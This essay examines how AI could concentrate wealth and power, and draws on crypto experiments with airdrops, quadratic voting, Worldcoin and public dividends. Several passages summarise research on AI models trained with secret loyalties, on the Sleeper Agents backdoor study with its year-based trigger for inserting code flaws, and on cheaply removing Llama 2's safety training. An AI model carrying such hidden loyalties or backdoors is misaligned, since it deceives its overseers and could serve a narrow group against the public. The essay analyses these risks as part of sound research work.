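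In one survey that Hadshar cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about automating all occupations, they put the date at 2116. The 69-year gap between their answers to two such similar questions suggests that they don't have a firm view.

Workers could lose bargaining power well before full automation. Suppose a strike costs a port's owner $10 million a day. If machines take over 80% of the work and can keep running during a strike, the loss falls to $2 million a day, and the owner can hold out for longer. But if the remaining staff include the only people who can bring ships in, they can still close the port. A small group of workers whom AI can't replace could keep a lot of power, or even gain some, while other workers lose it.

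Workers' bargaining power has already weakened a lot since the pandemic, when employers struggled for a while to find staff, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). AI is only one possible cause, as it is for the fall in labour's share of income.

Government payments could replace lost wages, but they wouldn't replace the bargaining power people have when they can withhold their labor. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, makes a related argument for keeping everyone in work instead of relying on cash: workers in a tight job market get several offers and can demand better conditions. Someone who lives on a monthly payment depends on the government to continue it.

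Governments also depend on workers for money. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, and corporate income tax about 11%. Healthy and educated people pay more tax, which gives even a selfish government a reason to look after them. 80,000 Hours worries that this reason would disappear if most tax revenue came from AI companies.

Oil states are the closest real example, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most people. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. The evidence from oil is mixed, and countries with strong institutions may be fairly safe.

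*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that businesses, governments and culture have served people's interests partly because they couldn't function without people's participation. As AI takes over more of the work and the decisions, these institutions could drift away from what people want without anyone planning it. Even owners could gradually lose control, because a company that lets AI make its decisions might beat one whose owners insist on making them. This danger differs from the one in crypto, where some people always ended up with the control that others lost. The argument is still almost entirely theoretical.

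### When nobody has to obey

Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to process paperwork, and any of them could refuse or work slowly. When senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden examine what could happen without these people. A head of state could have military AI systems built to be loyal to them personally instead of to the law. An AI company's leaders could secretly train models to serve them, and those models could pass on this loyalty when they help build later ones. A small group could also keep the best AI for hacking or military planning to itself.

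Some experimental evidence suggests that AI models could have secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Responding to such a simple trigger is still much easier than serving one person's interests for years while passing every inspection.

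AI systems could refuse illegal orders too, if developers trained them to. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, while soldiers decide individually. Suppose each of 100 officers has an independent 10% chance of refusing to join a coup. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If 100 copies of a single model replace the officers and all decide the same way, the chance is 10%. Real officers influence each other, and a single refusal might not stop a coup, but a government that relied on one model would lose much of this protection.

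Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Nobody has carried one out with AI, so this part of the argument is a forecast. It would come true only if armed forces gave AI systems a great deal of independence and the safeguards on those systems failed.

### Whether one developer could pull away

A single developer might gain power over its rivals as well as over workers. If AI speeds up its own development enough, a small lead in time could become a large lead in ability. A company three months ahead would have models about 19% more capable than its rivals' if AI's abilities double every year, but eight times as capable if they double every month.

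80,000 Hours suggests that such a company could "outgrow the world", gaining more than 99% of all resources by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose a company starts with 1% of the world economy, more than any company has today, and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would match the rest of the world combined in about 20 years and reach 99% in about 40. This would require rivals to fail to copy its technology, and governments to leave it alone, for all that time.

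So far, though, developers have rarely kept a clear lead for more than a few months, and open-weight models have followed closely. This is good evidence about the AI industry to date, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over most of the research, because the argument for a long-lasting lead predicts that leads will stay small until then. Such a lead is possible but speculative, as 80,000 Hours itself says.

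### Competition between AI companies

Atkinson (2026) relies on competition in his reply, *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*. He works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally supports the technology industry. He imagines AI raising US output from $27 trillion to $100 trillion and ridicules the idea that three or four AI companies would keep the difference. Hotels, car makers and insurers would still exist, he argues, and AI companies would have to compete to sell them a tool.

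He is probably right that AI companies won't take everything. But if a hotel chain replaces its receptionists with cheap AI, the savings could go to the hotel's owners instead of the AI company's, and the receptionists would be no better off. Some of the savings would reach guests through lower prices. Who gets the rest depends on who owns the companies, and the poorer half of Americans own only about 1% of stock market wealth, according to *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job* (Gioino, 2026).

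Competition among AI developers is much better at preventing one of them from gaining a runaway lead than at preventing a fall in the value of labour. Five companies competing hard could replace workers faster than a monopolist would, because they would charge less.

Atkinson also argues that replacing highly paid lawyers and consultants would reduce inequality, since everyone else would pay less for their services. This could narrow the gap among workers while widening the gap between workers and owners. The lawyers would have to find other work and might push down pay in the jobs they moved to.

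### Whether people will find other work

New technology has destroyed many kinds of jobs without leaving most people unemployed. Atkinson explains that automation lowers prices, so people spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. If a family saves $1,000 on legal fees and spends it in restaurants, the restaurants need more cooks.

This works as long as people can do the new jobs better or more cheaply than machines can. Atkinson thinks many jobs will stay human, including those of undertakers, nurses, plumbers and kindergarten teachers. Some customers will surely want a human nurse or teacher even if a robot is available, and laws may require people in other jobs. His claim that robots will never be good enough to be plumbers is harder to defend, because his only evidence is that the work is difficult.

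Forecasts for the next decade are less dramatic than the arguments on either side. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* that the US could create more jobs than automation replaces. About 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may need to change occupation. Only about one in seven workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential.

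There can therefore be enough jobs in total even though many people can't get them. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Gioino interviewed, gives the Great Depression as an example. Farms had become more productive and needed fewer workers, but displaced farmers couldn't move into other work until the government put people to work in the Second World War. Stiglitz fears the same could happen with AI, partly because technology billionaires who promote it also want a smaller government.

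Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the change to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took about 40 years to transform factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the building around many small motors and retrained the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will also adapt to AI gradually, at the pace people can change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI systems.

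Danish workers' small time savings and the low share of American workers who use AI in their jobs support this view. Impressive new models don't refute it, because it is about how fast people adopt AI rather than how fast AI improves. But a new company can organise itself around AI from the start and could take customers from businesses that adapt slowly. If people mainly supervise AI, their power will also depend on whether they can really stop it, and an employee who approves a thousand AI decisions a day probably can't.

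A slow transition would give workers and governments time to respond, which is valuable even if machines eventually do most of the work. But British workers waited about 60 years for wages to catch up with output, so slow change can still be hard on the people who live through it.

### Whether votes are enough

People can vote whether or not they have a job. Few retired people could harm the economy by going on strike, but politicians are afraid to cut Social Security or Medicare, which mainly serve older Americans and take up more than a third of federal spending. If most people stopped working, they could similarly use their votes to tax the owners of AI.

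But pensioners have advantages that unemployed people might lack. Most of them paid into the system, and today's workers support it partly because they expect to retire too. Pensioners also live in a country where officials still carry out laws that powerful people dislike.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that ruling elites have often granted the vote because they feared revolution. If that is right, people won the vote partly through their ability to threaten revolt, which automation might weaken. A right is usually easier to keep than to win, since voters can punish politicians who try to take the vote away. The danger of losing it would be greatest if AI also replaced the soldiers and officials who could refuse to help those politicians.

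Voters could also keep their rights but lose much of their influence. 80,000 Hours suggests that elections every few years may be too slow if AI changes the economy within months, and that people may rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them. Neither has happened on a large scale. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections but lost many of the races they cared about, and voters rejected nearly every data centre on the ballot. But those votes took place while the economy still depended on most people's work.

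## Attempts to spread ownership and control

Some crypto developers saw that open markets left most tokens with a few people, and tried to prevent this by changing how they issued tokens or counted votes. Proposals for AI rely more on governments, which could provide computing power, restrain dominant companies or take a stake in them on the public's behalf.

### Launches with no insider share

The simplest remedy for early insider ownership is to reserve nothing for insiders. Bitcoin started this way, and so did Yearn Finance in July 2020. Yearn moves deposits between crypto lending services in search of the best interest rate. Its founder, Andre Cronje, issued 30,000 tokens that carried votes on the project. He kept none and gave them all to people who deposited money in certain trading pools.

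The pools distributed tokens in proportion to deposits, so someone who put in $1 million earned 1,000 times as many as someone who put in $1,000. The launch removed the founder's advantage, but people who had more money or heard about it early still had an advantage.

Yearn also had nothing left to pay its developers with. In early 2021, token holders voted to create 6,666 more tokens, about a third of them for key contributors. The vote brought back an insider share, but at about 6% of the new total, it was much smaller than the 27% Monad's founding team held.

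### Giving tokens away

In an airdrop, a project gives free tokens to people who have already used it. It usually picks a past date, lists the addresses that had used the service by then, and lets the people who control those addresses claim tokens. Users can become owners without any savings, which should help spread both early ownership and control, since many of these tokens come with voting rights.

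Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023), in *Airdrops*, followed the tokens from nine large giveaways. They identified 3,569 addresses belonging to exchanges and checked whether each recipient's first move was to send the tokens to one of them. Five of the nine show the range:

| Project | Addresses that claimed | Tokens given away, as a share of total supply | Share of those tokens sent straight to an exchange |
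|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | 516 | 0.4% | 66% |
| 1inch | 43,806 | 5.6% | 59% |
| Uniswap | 221,087 | 13.7% | 44% |
| Arbitrum | 583,137 | 10.9% | 29% |
| dYdX | 72,870 | 16.8% | 14% |

The paper concludes that recipients quickly sold most of the tokens, but its own figures put the share above half only for Lido and 1inch. Some people may also have moved tokens to an exchange for safekeeping rather than to sell them. Still, for seven of the nine projects, half of those who used an exchange had done so within about a day.

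Recipients who sell their airdropped tokens get free money but give up the votes that come with them, so an airdrop can spread gains without spreading control for long. None of the nine projects gave away more than a fifth of its supply in these distributions, so the recipients could not have outvoted the other holders even if they had all kept their tokens.

The harder problem is that projects can see addresses but not the people behind them. Arbitrum gave each qualifying address between 625 and 10,250 tokens, which looks fairly equal, but a person with 100 such addresses could collect 100 grants. Pretending to be many people is called a Sybil attack. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (2025) used a list of 150 confirmed groups that had done this before a giveaway by Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. The groups had 3,551 wallets, an average of 24 each. *Detecting Sybil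 Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) counted 23,240 false identities among 193,701 addresses, or 12%, in data from a giveaway by the exchange Binance. The researchers had filtered the addresses first, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Projects have tried to catch these claimants by looking for wallets that behave alike. LayerZero offered them 15% of their tokens if they confessed. Messias and colleagues describe the contest as an arms race, because cheats can buy software that imitates ordinary users.

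The researchers also doubt that airdrops keep users. Arbitrum had 50% more active addresses after its airdrop, but rivals grew as much without one. Some of the research took place at Matter Labs, which develops ZKsync, one of those rivals, so the comparison may need independent confirmation.

### Making extra votes expensive

Quadratic voting, which the economists Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl developed, is meant to stop large holders from controlling every decision. A person who casts *n* votes on a question pays *n*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and two cost 4. With 100 credits, a voter could cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four.

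The rule aims to let people show how much they care. Suppose a voter would gain *v* if a proposal passed, and each extra vote raises its chance of passing by *p*. The voter's expected benefit from *n* votes is

*pvn* − *n*²,

which is highest when *n* = *pv*/2. Somebody who cares three times as much therefore casts three times as many votes. If two people would each gain 3 from a new park and one would lose 10, the park loses, although it would win under one vote each.

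Quadratic voting works best when everyone has the same number of credits. If people pay with money, a rich voter can easily afford 100 credits and will cast too many votes. In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives gave each member 100 credits to rank the bills they wanted to fund. Handing out equal credits was easy because everybody knew who the 41 members were.

As with the square-root rule for validators, a cheat on a blockchain can split the votes between false identities. With *k* of them, *N* votes cost

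*k*(*N*/*k*)² = *N*²/*k*.

Under quadratic voting, 100 votes cost one person 10,000 credits, but only 1,000 if that person poses as ten people. If they pose as 100 people, the votes cost 100 credits, the same as under ordinary token voting. Quadratic voting therefore weakens large holders only if somebody can check that each voter is a different person.

### The World project

Sam Altman, Alex Blania and Max Novendstern founded Worldcoin, now called World, to make that check. People who sign up look into the Orb, a sphere that photographs their face and irises, and the system checks that they haven't already registered. They then get a World ID on their phone, which they can use to show a website that they are a unique human without revealing who they are. Many have also received a token called WLD.

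When the token launched in July 2023, Altman and Blania wrote that the project might eventually point the way to a basic income funded by AI. If a system can recognise each person only once, it can pay everyone the same amount, whatever they own and however many wallets they have.

However, WLD doesn't give its holders a claim on AI's profits. OpenAI is a separate company. WLD isn't equity even in Tools for Humanity, the company behind the Orb, as a spokesperson confirmed, according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026). Unless someone pays AI profits into the system, holders can only use WLD in World's network or sell it.

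World set aside 75% of its 10 billion tokens for the community, 13.5% for investors in Tools for Humanity, 9.8% for the initial development team and 1.7% as a reserve. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) reported that the non-community share had grown from 20% to 25%. Of the 143 million tokens available at launch, 43 million were for verified users and 100 million were lent to trading firms, according to Fortune (2023). Americans got none because of legal uncertainty.

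A year later, more than six million people had verified themselves and users had claimed about 211 million tokens, according to ForkLog's *Worldcoin Token Surges 34% Following Extended Lock-up Period*. Those tokens made up 77% of the circulating supply but only 2% of the full supply. World also extended the release of 80% of insiders' tokens from three years to five.

By April 2026 one listed company, Eightco, held more than 283 million WLD, according to a company press release carried by AAP (2026). That is more than all users combined had claimed in the first year. The non-profit World Foundation, which manages the community's tokens, has sold WLD to investors. Blockworks' *World’s biometric identity ambitions draw $135M in fresh funding* reported a 2025 sale to buyers including Andreessen Horowitz. A sale in early 2026 raised $65 million at about 27 cents per token, or about 240 million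 tokens. The foundation probably sold from the community's share, so a large community allocation doesn't guarantee that ordinary users will get the tokens.

WLD traded above $3 on its first day and reached almost $11 in March 2024. It had fallen to around 28 cents by April 2026, according to Blockport's *Worldcoin to Cut Daily WLD Unlocks 43% on July 24* (2026), and was at 37 cents that July. Verified users had claimed an average of about 35 tokens each by mid-2024. Those tokens would have been worth about $385 at the peak and about $13 in July 2026, so most people who sold early did better than those who kept their tokens.

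WLD would not have provided much of a basic income even at a high price. World hoped to sign up a billion people. If World split the community's 7.5 billion tokens equally among them, each person would get 7.5 tokens, worth $2.78 at the July 2026 price and about $83 at the peak. By July 2026, 18 million people had verified themselves, less than 2% of the target.

Regulators objected to how World recruited those people. In Kenya it offered tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly $50) and registered more than 350,000 people within a week of its launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. In May 2025 the High Court ruled the data collection unlawful, partly because World had used tokens to induce people to consent, and ordered World to delete the data. The Katiba Institute, which brought the case, has since welcomed the deletion.

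In October 2025, the Philippine privacy regulator ordered World to stop operating, for similar reasons (BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations*). Hong Kong's regulator had done so in 2024 because it considered the collection of face and iris images excessive. Tools for Humanity said it doesn't store or sell biometric data and planned to contest the Philippine order, which it thought would deprive millions of people of protection from scams (Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025)).

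The Kenyan and Philippine decisions raise a serious problem for this way of sharing wealth. A payment large enough to help poor people may also pressure them to give up something they would rather keep. A government that already knows who its citizens are can pay them without asking for anything new.

World now talks less about the coin and more about identity. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 World began offering World ID to businesses that use Zoom, so that people on a video call can prove they aren't AI fakes. World will put Orbs in clients' offices. Torpey points out that Altman's other company, OpenAI, makes convincing fake videos easier to produce. Tools for Humanity announced layoffs in June, on the day OpenAI said it had filed for an IPO.

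World has probably come closer than any other crypto project to giving an equal grant to each person instead of each wallet. Its ID could also make quadratic voting safer, though someone could still buy verified people's votes. But users would depend on World to recognise them as human, which would give its operators a new kind of control.

### Open models and public computing power

Releasing a model's weights openly weakens AI companies' control over access, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. However, open release gives users no share of the developers' profits.

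The permanence of a release is also the main safety objection to it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. That model couldn't do much harm, but the same method would be worrying if used on one that could help build a biological weapon. A developer could delay releasing a model until defenders have had time to use an equally capable one. This would help with software flaws, which people can patch, but much less with a pathogen that has no vaccine.

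Public computing power addresses the cost of training. Konwinski complains that the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs can hardly use the most advanced systems built on their research. Governments have started to buy or rent machines for them. Britain's largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 320 times as much computing power in December 2025.

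A machine of that size can't train a competitor to OpenAI's best model, but researchers can use it to test the safety of existing models or build smaller ones for medicine and climate science. Dividing its computing time among hundreds of projects helps more people but makes it even less of a challenge to the largest developers. Officials also have to decide who gets to use it, and much of the money goes to Nvidia.

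### Alternatives to the largest companies

The Decentralization Research Center looked for such alternatives in an October 2026 report by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen. They drew on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and the training of frontier models remain concentrated, but working alternatives exist everywhere else. They argue that these alternatives don't need to match the frontier to be useful.

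The center has an interest in this conclusion. It promotes decentralisation, has published policy proposals for "a flourishing blockchain industry", and wrote an earlier paper with the blockchain company Flashbots. The interviewees build or study the alternatives, and the builders wrote the report's three case studies, including one by the Ethereum Foundation. The finding that the systems work is believable, but it doesn't show how much business or control has moved away from the large companies, because a working system may have very few users.

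Many of the alternatives depend on the two exceptions. A local health service can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it still needs somebody to make the chips and train the next model.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticises groups that want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to affected communities. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, the essay argues that community projects will never match the leading models and can't change the fact that few organisations produce them. It also argues that protecting the most powerful models from theft, or limiting dangerous abilities, requires governments to coordinate. But it sees value in having many independent institutions that use AI, because developers would have to satisfy all of them rather than win over one regulator.

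Spreading control can also make it hard to find anyone responsible for a mistake, as an article in a student journal at Bowdoin College warns. If a hospital's AI harms a patient, the hospital, the model's host and its volunteer developers may blame one another. A law could solve much of this problem by making the hospital responsible for any AI system it chooses to use.

### Competition rules

Competition authorities can block mergers, stop a cloud provider from favouring its own models, or make a dominant company license its technology. These measures weaken companies' control over access and can lower prices. Barr calls competition important for sharing the gains but doesn't think it would reduce inequality on its own, because labour and capital markets also affect who receives the money.

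A US case from 1956 offers some evidence on compulsory licensing. To settle an antitrust suit, the telephone monopoly Bell agreed to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those on the transistor. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that other companies then innovated more for years, but only outside telecommunications. In that industry, Bell still made its own equipment and bought little from anyone else, so the free patents were of little use to competitors.

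Forcing an AI developer to license a model might similarly do little if rivals can't reach customers or rent chips to run it. Rules about chips and cloud services might therefore have to come first. A regulator could also go too far, because companies that expect to have to share every successful model have less reason to spend billions on training one.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Competition and public computing power would do little for someone who loses their job to AI and owns no shares. Several proposals would give such people part of the capital. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman suggested that large companies pay a yearly tax, in shares, worth 2.5% of their market value. He estimated that this tax and a tax on land could together give every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade, if company and land values roughly doubled.

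New Savanna's *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI* (2026) quotes extracts from an April 2026 New York Times essay by Jennifer Harris, who worked on economic policy in the Biden White House. She describes think-tank proposals for taxes that would give the public shares in large AI firms. The income could pay for a stronger safety net or go directly to workers. She cites an estimate that governments lose 10 to 15 cents in tax for every dollar of income that moves from workers to owners, so a public stake could also replace some lost revenue.

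Harris is even keener on helping more firms become worker-owned cooperatives, because workers who run a firm are more likely to use AI in ways that make their own work more valuable. That would spread control as well as gains, but only among people who still work at such firms.

Alaska has tested the idea of a public dividend with oil money. Its voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, and the state constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into it. The fund invests the money around the world. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal dividend each year, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

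Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found that the dividend had no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Economists at the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that the payments kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year out of poverty. These findings are encouraging, but they don't show how people would behave if they had to live on a dividend, since Alaska's is only one or two thousand dollars.

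The dividend has also proved easier to cut than its supporters hoped. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaskan voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. But when oil revenue collapsed in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and the state's supreme court then ruled that the legislature could decide the amount each year. Legislators now have to divide the same money between the dividend and services such as schools and roads.

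Unlike Alaska's oil, AI does not already belong to the public. Alaska's fund is also very large relative to the state's small population, at more than $100,000 per resident. At Anthropic's IPO price and OpenAI's last reported valuation, the two companies are worth about $1.95 trillion. A 10% public stake would be worth $195 billion, or around $570 per American. If a fund holding that stake paid out 5% a year, each person would get about $29.

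If AI comes to do most human work, AI companies may be worth far more, and a stake in them would pay most when people most needed the money. But much of the profit could go to businesses that use AI, such as a hotel chain that replaces its receptionists. A fund that owned part of every large company, as in Altman's plan, would share in those gains too.

Taking shares without paying for them can also discourage investment. Suppose investors expect a $100 project to return $108. If the government takes a tenth of that, they are left with $97.20 and won't invest. They would still fund a project they expected to return $200, so the damage depends on how many investments are barely worthwhile. The government could avoid this by buying shares at the market price, but it would then be another late buyer with a lot to lose if AI stocks fell.

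A public stake could create a new concentration of control. If companies issued new shares equal to 2.5% of the total every year and a state fund kept them, after *t* years it would own

1 − 0.975ᵗ

of each company. That is 22% after ten years and a majority after 28. A government with that many votes could direct the companies that supply most people's information. It would also lose money whenever it passed a safety rule that reduced their profits.

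Altman's plan would have given citizens shares directly, but people who can sell their shares often do, as the airdrops showed. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and managers and wealthy outsiders bought control of the companies. Alaskans can't sell their right to future dividends from the state's fund, so that right stays widely spread. If a public fund held shares without votes, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, the public would share in the gains but have no say in what the companies build.
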